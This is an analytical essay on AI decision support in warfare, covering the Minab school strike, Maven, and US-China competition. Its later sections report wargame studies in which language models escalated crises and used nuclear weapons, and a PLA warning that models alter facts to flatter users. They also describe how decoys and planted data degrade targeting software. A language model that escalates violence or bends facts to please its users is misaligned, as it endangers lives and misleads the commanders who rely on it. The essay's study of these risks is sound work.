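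Speed decides some contests. A crew that needs three minutes to identify an incoming missile may be killed before it can fire. Speed also allows many attacks at once. If an air force strikes 1,000 targets in a day, the defender has little time to move launchers, replace dead commanders or repair radars, all of which it could do if the strikes were spread over a month. Jones described leadership strikes and missile barrages in Iran that happened simultaneously but would have been spread over weeks in earlier wars. This compression of attacks is probably the best argument for tempo, and the early drop in launches supports it.

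But a surprise attack at that scale depends more on a target list prepared long in advance than on fast analysis during the war. The advantage also shrinks after the first strike, because the remaining targets are harder to find and the defender has started to adapt.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, accepts that competition rewards speed but is alarmed by where this leads. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, he discussed a possible "flash war", in which automated systems escalate too quickly for people to control. His interviewer, Rodriguez, recalled a case in which a faster response would have been much worse. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five incoming American missiles, and correctly treated it as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more.

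### Abundant targets and restraint

Faster analysis can also change how much force a military uses. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky make this argument in "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

The laws of war do not oblige anyone to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. AI weakens the last of these limits. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Over a year, the AI system would find about 180 times as many.

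The rule of proportionality does little to limit total civilian deaths, because it weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time. If one lawful strike in ten kills a civilian, 100 lawful strikes kill about ten civilians and 18,250 kill about 1,800.

Shany and Shereshevsky consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision support, such as presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that stricter limits might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

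He also says that the argument is theoretical and that a military with deep enmity towards its opponent might cause as much destruction without AI. The Iran war gives the argument mixed support. Aircraft, crews and munitions also limited the US campaign, so a longer target list could not by itself have produced many more strikes. But Just Security reports that the list increasingly included "dual-use" targets, which serve civilians as well as the military. This shift would be expected if a force kept looking for targets after the obvious ones were gone, whether or not it used AI to find them.

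The number of targets is also only a rough guide to civilian deaths. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month in Gaza. Vision of Humanity cites a human rights group's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, where the combined US and Israeli pace was higher at the start. The counts use different methods, but the gap suggests that where an army strikes and how much civilian harm its rules allow matter at least as much as how many targets it has. A commander could also use a longer list to choose the targets that endanger the fewest people.

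### What the rules require of human approval

Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal ones. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgment but does not cover decision support. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update President Trump ordered will reduce human input. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, the 90-day deadline for the update passed in early September 2026, and the order also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. Even a strict new version would not cover target recommendations unless the Pentagon widens the directive's scope.

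Military doctrine may be moving towards requiring less human approval. Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, published on a software company's blog, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved changes to its joint targeting doctrine that include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If so, an officer who previously had to authorise a strike could instead be watching for a reason to stop it. The blog is thin evidence for such a large change. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that its own targeting doctrine follows an updated joint version and that the Air Force has added requirements to reduce civilian harm. In public, US commanders still distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

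Britain and NATO use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. NATO's principles cover AI in defence generally, so they should apply to decision support as well as weapons. But "appropriate" is vague about how long a human review should take, and could describe one of 20 minutes or 20 seconds.

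Most international negotiation on military AI has been about weapons. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that decision support raises problems these talks have neglected or left out. In June 2026, states held informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI more broadly, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations for those exchanges.

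A more precise rule would limit how many targets one person may approve. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each target can review 24 in an eight-hour shift. If approvals were capped at 24 per shift, a headquarters that found 5,000 targets a day would build up a queue unless it added reviewers, and commanders would at least see the shortage. Otherwise, reviewers would spend less time on each target, and commanders couldn't detect this from the number of targets struck.

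## The Minab school strike and the checks that failed

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least two US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the building as a military facility, years after it had become a school. That error predated both the war and the AI used to help plan it. Several later checks could have caught the error, and accounts differ on whether AI weakened those checks.

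The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", but also that he didn't think the United States did it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and thereby committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective.

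### The morning of 28 February

The US and Israeli strikes across Iran began on a Saturday, which is a school day there. The first came at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools were closing, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

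The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. Airwars (2026) collected later times, including about 11.16 from a teacher injured in the schoolyard and 11.20 from an Iranian news site. The later times are more convincing because the first social media posts about the strike appeared shortly after 11.30. A second missile followed within about a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said this second missile hit the area where the principal had moved a group of pupils for safety. Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

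Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites state media for a toll of at least 175. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. The UN mission also gives 157 and 123, possibly because it used the same list.

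The counts of 156 and 157 are the most reliable because they are based on individual names. The prosecutor also had no obvious reason to lower a number that his government had turned into a symbol.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago, but it still stood inside the compound's outer wall. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), but the US record did not change.

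Staff had years to notice this through a slow review process, but mostly failed. They reviewed the building several times without updating the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. One reason may be that Iran's navy was a low priority. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, had focused more on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to the New York Times (2026). Software that compared old and new images of every listed site, including low-priority ones, would have had a good chance of spotting a new wall and entrance.

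One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that tool was not connected to the official target database, and the people who develop targets never learned that the building was a school. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The official database dates from the 1980s, relies heavily on manual entry, and is years overdue for replacement by an automated system called MARS. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

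This is the clearest case in which better-connected software would have helped, even without AI. A link between the two systems could have shown the analyst's note beside the official label. Someone would still have had to decide which was right, but the disagreement would have been a reason to look again. More time alone would have helped much less, because reviewers had no reason to search a separate tool for a note they did not know existed.

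The Pentagon's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites should have been a separate safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office. The staff had not added the Minab school before the cuts, but they might have done so in the following months if the work had continued.

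### The checks before the strike

Central Command had probably kept the compound on its list of deliberate targets, which staff select and study long before a war. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images in detail. But the New York Times reported that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old, so a reviewer who compared the compound's old label with that imagery would have confirmed the label.

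Commanders can also request target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

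If the sources are right, this was probably the most serious failure, because the commanders knew that the records might be wrong. A slower process would probably have caught the mistake at this point if reviewers had used the extra time to get a new image or search the web. They could have done this during the months of preparation for the war, since 100 analysts spending an hour on each target could have checked 1,000 targets in ten hours. Better software would have made little difference to commanders willing to bypass a warning, unless the software blocked every target with an expired record until someone renewed the record.

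Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error even with a faulty database. Part of their job is to watch who enters and leaves a building so that they can tell a headquarters from a school (Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). Iran's education ministry said the Minab school had 264 pupils, so footage of a single school morning would very likely have shown what the building was.

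No such specialists assessed the site, according to a Bloomberg investigation. The Pentagon had once employed more than 150, but only about two dozen remained, and Central Command had lost all its own. The Pentagon had polled its top commanders on three options, all involving deep cuts or abolition, and every commander opposed cutting the programme.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, describes how the programme lost staff and funding without a formal decision to end it. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its civilian-harm plan. Two senior officials then proposed major changes. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but parts of the department had already reassigned or lost many of the specialists and stopped funding a data platform due to open in October 2025. Joint Staff and command officials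 told the Inspector General that the cuts also increased the risk to missions and US personnel.

The cuts made a mistake more likely, but a full staff might still have missed this one. The specialists could not have spent a whole morning watching each of the first day's targets, and they might not have given priority to a compound labelled as a naval base.

The last chance came after the war had started. A person quoted by The Intercept (2026) said good practice is to examine the target and the civilians around it as close to real time as possible. The sky over Minab was clear that morning, and children were at the school for about 90 minutes after the first strikes. A person or a computer-vision model could have detected them on a live feed. But this would have required a drone or satellite over Minab while the rest of the campaign was starting, and a commander willing to delay the attack.

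### Competing accounts of AI's role

Some people initially speculated that AI was to blame because US forces were using Claude through Maven. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site already on the list. They added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

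Bloomberg's September investigation attributed a larger role to AI. It relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The officials said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff then trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

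Overreliance on AI was one of several causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The newsletter post *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists all of these, so its headline overstates AI's role. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

The accounts from March and September agree that the record was wrong before Maven used it. They differ over what happened next. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they took part in the review, whereas Albergotti's spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Still, Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and officials who helped to run a failed process might prefer to share the blame with a computer. The evidence for the main failures is uneven:

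| Failure | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The target database still listed the school as a military site | Several news reports with separate sources |
| Automation bias | Some staff trusted Maven's recommendation too much | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Organisational choice | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | CNN's sources |
| Organisational choice | The Pentagon lost most of its civilian-harm staff | The Inspector General and several news reports |

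Without the data error, Maven's recommendation would not have endangered the school. The case for automation bias depends on whether staff would have checked more carefully if the same target had come from a human analyst. They might not have, since the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from a human officer. Commanders who knowingly used old data to act faster were taking a risk, which is different from automation bias.

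Maven could also have contributed even if no one trusted it too much. Bloomberg reported that it cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, which left staff less time to notice anything strange. But no one had corrected the database during years of slower work, so the extra hours would have helped only if staff had used them to find new evidence.

As with Lavender, the system's logs could settle much of this, especially whether the warning about the record's age appeared on anyone's screen. Neither the logs nor the review is public. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the review in April, but Central Command kept it for further examination. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The Democrats then won control of Congress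 and promised to investigate Hegseth, according to CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026).

The secrecy may also have slowed learning inside the military. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used those findings. As of early July, the command had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts study all available imagery and intelligence. A US official said that the independent investigation replaced that stage. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

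### Central Command's changes

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

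There is a good case for these automatic checks. The Minab school was in public listings, and comparing every target with such listings is tedious work that software does well and people rarely have time for. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that the software flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest. Analysts would then have about 59 records to examine instead of 1,000, including nine of the ten errors.

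The tenth error could become harder to find, because its record would have passed an automatic check and reviewers might take that as proof that the record is correct, which would be another case of automation bias. Spot checks of unflagged targets would reduce this risk.

Nobody outside the military knows how many sites were mislabelled. Cooper said that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, only Minab matched a US strike, while Bowman's sources described scores of incidents across the US and Israeli campaigns that deserved at least a first review. Even a full count of casualties would miss mislabelled buildings that were empty.

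Maven also cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst rejects a target in Maven, the old label stays in the database for later users until someone changes it. Better checks in Maven would therefore not remove the need to replace the 1980s database.

The software's accuracy is another worry. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. The models have probably improved since then, and matching an address against a list of schools is much easier than recognising a vehicle in fog. Still, the figures are a good reason not to rely on computer vision alone to decide what a building is. Public listings are not fully reliable either, because an enemy could register a missile depot as a school. If that happened often, analysts might start to dismiss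 the flags.

The most serious objection is that commanders reportedly had warnings before the Minab strike and bypassed them. More accurate flags will not help if a commander can ignore them just as easily, or if too few people can follow them up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017, before Hegseth's cuts and before Maven used language models, he could barely find people for the work.

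At the end of August, Hegseth had not yet approved a proposal to rebuild the civilian-harm staff to about 70 people, less than half its former size. The new rules for refreshing targets address the reported failure more directly than the AI checks do, but only if a commander in a hurry cannot waive them.

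## Whether the advantage lasts when the opponent has similar systems

If both sides in a war adopt the same decision support, both can still make fewer mistakes or need fewer staff, but neither can keep the advantage of acting first. Whether American forces would keep an advantage over a rival such as China therefore depends on what the software improves and how much of the improvement comes from people, data and networks that the rival can't easily copy.

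### When both sides speed up

An absolute gain is worth having whatever the opponent does, but speed is mostly a relative gain, which exists only in comparison with the opponent. In the earlier example, a headquarters cut its decision cycle from 120 minutes to 48. The table shows how many cycles side A completes for each one side B completes.

| | B takes 120 minutes | B takes 48 minutes |
|---|---|---|
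| **A takes 120 minutes** | 1 | 0.4 |
| **A takes 48 minutes** | 2.5 | 1 |

A is better off speeding up whether or not B does, and the same is true for B, so both will probably end up at 48 minutes. The ratio is then back to one, as it was when both took 120, but each side has less time to notice a mistake before it acts again. Suppose it takes five hours to find out that a strike hit the wrong building. In that time, a force that acts every 120 minutes will act twice more, and one that acts every 48 minutes will act six more times.

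A commander could instead spend the saved time on checking, but would then complete only 0.4 cycles for every one a fast opponent completes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. The table assumes that only speed matters, which is roughly true of a missile duel but not of a siege.

Absolute gains remain even when the opponent has similar systems. If better checks keep a school off a target list, the pupils are safer whether or not the enemy uses the same checks. A corps that needs 20 people for targeting instead of 2,000 can give the rest different work, even if the enemy's corps does the same. Neither side gains an edge in numbers, but both armies cost less to run. An opponent can still try to undo these gains by deceiving the software.

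### What a rival cannot quickly copy

Two armies with identical software may get different results from it. In the launcher example, one analyst paired with the AI was right 84% of the time, while another paired with the same AI made better use of its advice and was right 92% of the time. Well-trained staff could therefore give one side an advantage that the other cannot match by buying the same software.

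Delegation could matter even more. If one side lets a junior commander on the spot approve a strike in five minutes, while the other refers it to a headquarters that takes 20, the first side's cycle falls from 48 minutes to 33 and it completes about 1.5 cycles for each one the opponent completes. Finding the target and preparing options takes only eight of the 48 minutes in the faster cycle, so software that did this work instantly would cut the cycle only to 40 minutes, for a ratio of 1.2.

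Western armies use the term mission command for an approach in which the senior commander explains the aim and junior commanders decide how to achieve it. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI suits this approach well because software can condense the mass of data that units send up and return only what each junior commander needs. They cite research in which extra information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse.

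They also accept that the same software could undermine delegation. A general who can watch every platoon on a screen may start directing them, as the battalion commander in the Marine Corps manual did with his lieutenant. Their article proposes a framework but does not test it. Its opening scene is also less reassuring than they seem to intend. A Ukrainian captain receives an alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the full video feeds. The strike hits a ravine, and the reader never learns what was in it.

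Combat experience is harder to copy than software, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are ready for battle, drawing partly on accounts from foreign sailors, pilots and soldiers who have encountered the PLA. Wars also produce data. The search for Russian equipment in Ukraine, for example, produced data for American recognition models. But that data becomes outdated, and a model trained on Russian vehicles in open fields might do much worse at recognizing Chinese vehicles in a Taiwanese city.

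The United States currently has an advantage in computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's export policy, but there is other evidence that Chinese chips are not as good. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the military have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). A shortage of chips limits the training of new models more than the use of existing ones, so it would slow China's progress without disabling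 the systems the PLA already has.

Allies add sensors and data if their systems can connect. Ukraine's Delta, a command system that combines reports from many sources on one map, worked with 15 command systems from ten countries at a NATO exercise in July 2024, according to Matei and Reed. Few of China's partners could offer it a network of that size. But each country's laws restrict what data it may share, and an enemy can jam the network's links.

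### How quickly the software spreads

The opposing view is that most of this lead is temporary because software is much easier to copy than an aircraft carrier. The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, reportedly with no effect on operations, which is good evidence for this view. If one military can replace its language model that quickly, another can install a comparable one, so the model is unlikely to provide a lasting advantage. Some of Maven's current models are open-weight, so a rival can use them too, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

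A country can also build the system around the model without a budget as large as America's. Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map and grew into a cloud-based system for the whole military. Its Avengers application detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once. Ukraine built much of this while at war, though with considerable help from its partners.

Rivals can learn from American successes too. In October 2026 the PLA's newspaper published an analysis of Maven, China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military promotes its intelligent transformation with the Maven system"). It explains how Maven combines data, ranks threats and matches weapons to targets, and describes American plans to connect it to more weapons and allies. A description is less useful than the code, but Chinese developers can learn from it which ideas worked and avoid some of the failures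 of Maven's early years.

The argument that a lead will last and the argument that rivals will quickly copy it concern different parts of the system. A rival can obtain a good model in months, but connecting 179 data sources and teaching tens of thousands of people to use the result took the United States most of a decade. A rival that started today would probably need several years. The value of such a lead depends on the length of the war. A two-year lead would have outlasted the first 38 days of the Iran war, but the war in Ukraine that began in 2022 gave both sides years to copy each other.

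### Evidence from Iran, Ukraine and China

The Iran war is a very poor test of what happens when both sides have similar systems. China Military Online credits Maven with screening more than 1,000 important targets in that war and cutting the time from detection to strike to minutes. But the United States also had air superiority, far better aircraft and a target list that its analysts had kept for years, so its air force would have outmatched Iran's even without AI.

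Ukraine is a closer match because Russia also fields digital command and reconnaissance systems, although much less is public about how well they work. Peter Layton, a military researcher, argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that such systems encourage positional warfare, in which each side tries to destroy the other's forces faster than it can replace them. Software can count destroyed tanks but can't easily measure the surprise or panic on which the alternative, manoeuvre warfare, depends. Layton therefore expects the fighting to stagnate when both sides use decision support.

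Layton notes that Delta came into much wider use in 2023, the year the war in Ukraine became positional, but he calls a causal link "conceivable, but unprovable". His caution is justified, because minefields, cheap drones and shortages of troops and shells could all have produced the same result. He also suggests that decision support partly offset Russia's greater numbers, and mentions the fighting north of Kyiv, where Ukrainian forces defeated an enemy with a twelvefold advantage. But that battle took place in early 2022, before Delta's wider use.

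Parity could also lead to stalemate in a simpler way. If both sides can see any large force as it assembles, neither can gather one without losing much of it, whatever their software is good at measuring. Each side would still need its own system, because switching it off would leave that side blind against an opponent who could still see. But when both sides have good systems, the systems would help whichever side is defending more than the side attacking.

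The evidence from China is about intentions. Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, in July 2026 that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system". Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who runs an army engineering university, wrote in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should generate the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. The PLA Daily article *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) describes studying how AI helps combat operations as key to gaining an advantage.

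Chinese military writers also share many of their American counterparts' worries. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in June 2026 because models may alter facts to suit their users' biases. The newspaper has long held that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can hold to this position, and Zhu's proposal for automated decisions is hard to reconcile with it.

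None of these writings measures how well Chinese systems work or how Chinese officers use them. But they suggest that both sides would probably have decision support in a war between the United States and China.

### How an opponent can blunt the system

Decoys worsen a detector's greatest weakness, its false alarms. In the earlier example, the software raised 1,470 alerts, of which 32% were correct. Suppose the enemy adds 1,000 decoys and the software flags 95% of them, the same rate as for real launchers. It then raises 2,420 alerts, of which only 20% are correct. The software still recognises launchers as well as before, but at a minute per alert, the review takes 40 hours of work instead of 24.5. The attacker also wastes a bomb or a missile on any decoy that gets past the reviewers.

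Misleading data can do similar harm without a physical object. An enemy might plant a report, tamper with a database or release only the true facts that point to a wrong conclusion. The faulty record of the Minab school was an honest error that stayed in the database for years, so a deliberate one might last as long. China Military Online also points out that storing so much classified data in one place is a security risk.

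Jamming interrupts the links between sensors, headquarters and weapons. If it forces a headquarters to work by hand in a quarter of its cycles, the average cycle rises from 48 minutes to 66, assuming the staff can still complete a manual cycle in 120 minutes. A staff that has spent years approving the software's suggestions may need longer. An army that expects jamming therefore has a good reason to keep practising without AI, even if this looks inefficient in peacetime.

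Dispersal means spreading forces out and moving them often. An attacker can find ten launchers in one depot with a single search and strike them together, but needs ten searches if they are spread across ten villages. Any that leave within half an hour will escape even the faster cycle. But scattered units are harder to supply and command, and they cannot easily combine for an attack. The side with good decision support therefore gains something by making the enemy disperse, even if it never finds the launchers.

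According to China Military Online, Maven's accuracy drops markedly under strong jamming, in cities and against camouflage. The article gives no figures and has an obvious interest in reassuring Chinese readers, but its claim fits the Pentagon's 2024 data, which also showed a steep fall in bad conditions. Both sides can jam, use camouflage and fight in cities. In a war between equals, each side's system would probably be less accurate than its peacetime tests suggested, so each would lose some of the improvement in its own performance as well as any advantage over the other.

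### Whether mutual speed makes escalation likelier

If both sides run 48-minute cycles, a headquarters hit by an unexpected strike may have to respond before it knows whether the enemy meant to widen the war or made a mistake. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies this argument to nuclear powers. AI speeds up the war, even though it may seem to give leaders more time by clarifying the situation, and hurried leaders can miss subtle signals that an enemy is holding back. Johnson acknowledges that his case is mostly deductive because evidence about nuclear escalation is so scarce.

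In principle, leaders could use the time that AI saves to think. That would be difficult for two sides in the prisoner's dilemma described above, although political leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons are under less pressure than a missile crew to match the enemy minute by minute.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a single language model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and its models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now very old.

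*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a wargame about a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose where to aim. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to use these models to predict how a particular enemy leader will behave.

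In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing. Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them. In the main text, Payne attributes the other two to a rule that randomly made some moves more violent, but a few of his footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's own choices.

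The rules of the game probably explain much of this. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and it won outright if it gained enough. A player that never escalated was therefore likely to lose. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four open-ended games and lost all of them. It was far more aggressive in its eight games with a deadline and won six.

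A deadline in Payne's game is the last turn on which a player can avoid defeat. It does not give the model less time to think, so this deadline effect does not show that haste leads to escalation. The result is more relevant to a leader who believes they must act now or lose the chance. Fast systems on both sides could encourage that belief if each side expects whoever strikes first to win. Payne also notes that the deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than their deadlines.

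The sides were most evenly matched when each model played a copy of itself, and the outcomes of these games varied widely. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that equal systems must always produce stability or always produce disaster.

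A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, four of them Chinese. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear threats or use least often and GLM, also Chinese, most often, so the models did not divide along national lines.

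Part of the difference from Payne's 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, about 47% of 31-decision games would include nuclear use. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to Payne's rules, since nothing in the benchmark rewarded a more forceful answer.

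The benchmark's finding on consistency matters more for a commander who uses such a model as an adviser. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would get a confident answer and no sign that the next might be different. The study has no human answers for comparison, and experts might be inconsistent too.

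Simple instructions can make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small open-weight model. Asking it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per setting of a single model are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. GPT-5.2's record in the open-ended games suggests that restraint can hurt one side if the other exploits it.

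Models made the decisions in all these simulations except the human half of the one by Lamparth and colleagues, whereas commanders now use models for advice. A model's tendency to make nuclear threats matters only if people follow its recommendations, and none of the studies tested whether they do. The danger from speed doesn't depend on aggressive models, because two cautious staffs using software that didn't favor escalation could still misread an accident if they had to respond within 48 minutes. Faster decisions on both sides probably raise the risk of escalation, but the case for this rests more on the shortage of time than on the simulations.

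### The US-China understanding of November 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

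After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", but he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If it covers only major operations, a president who orders an air campaign satisfies it for every strike in the campaign. Even if it covers every decision, it would barely affect decision support, because a person already accepts or rejects each recommendation, and an officer who does so in 20 seconds is still involved. The agreement would mainly restrict weapons and launch systems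 that act without anyone's approval.

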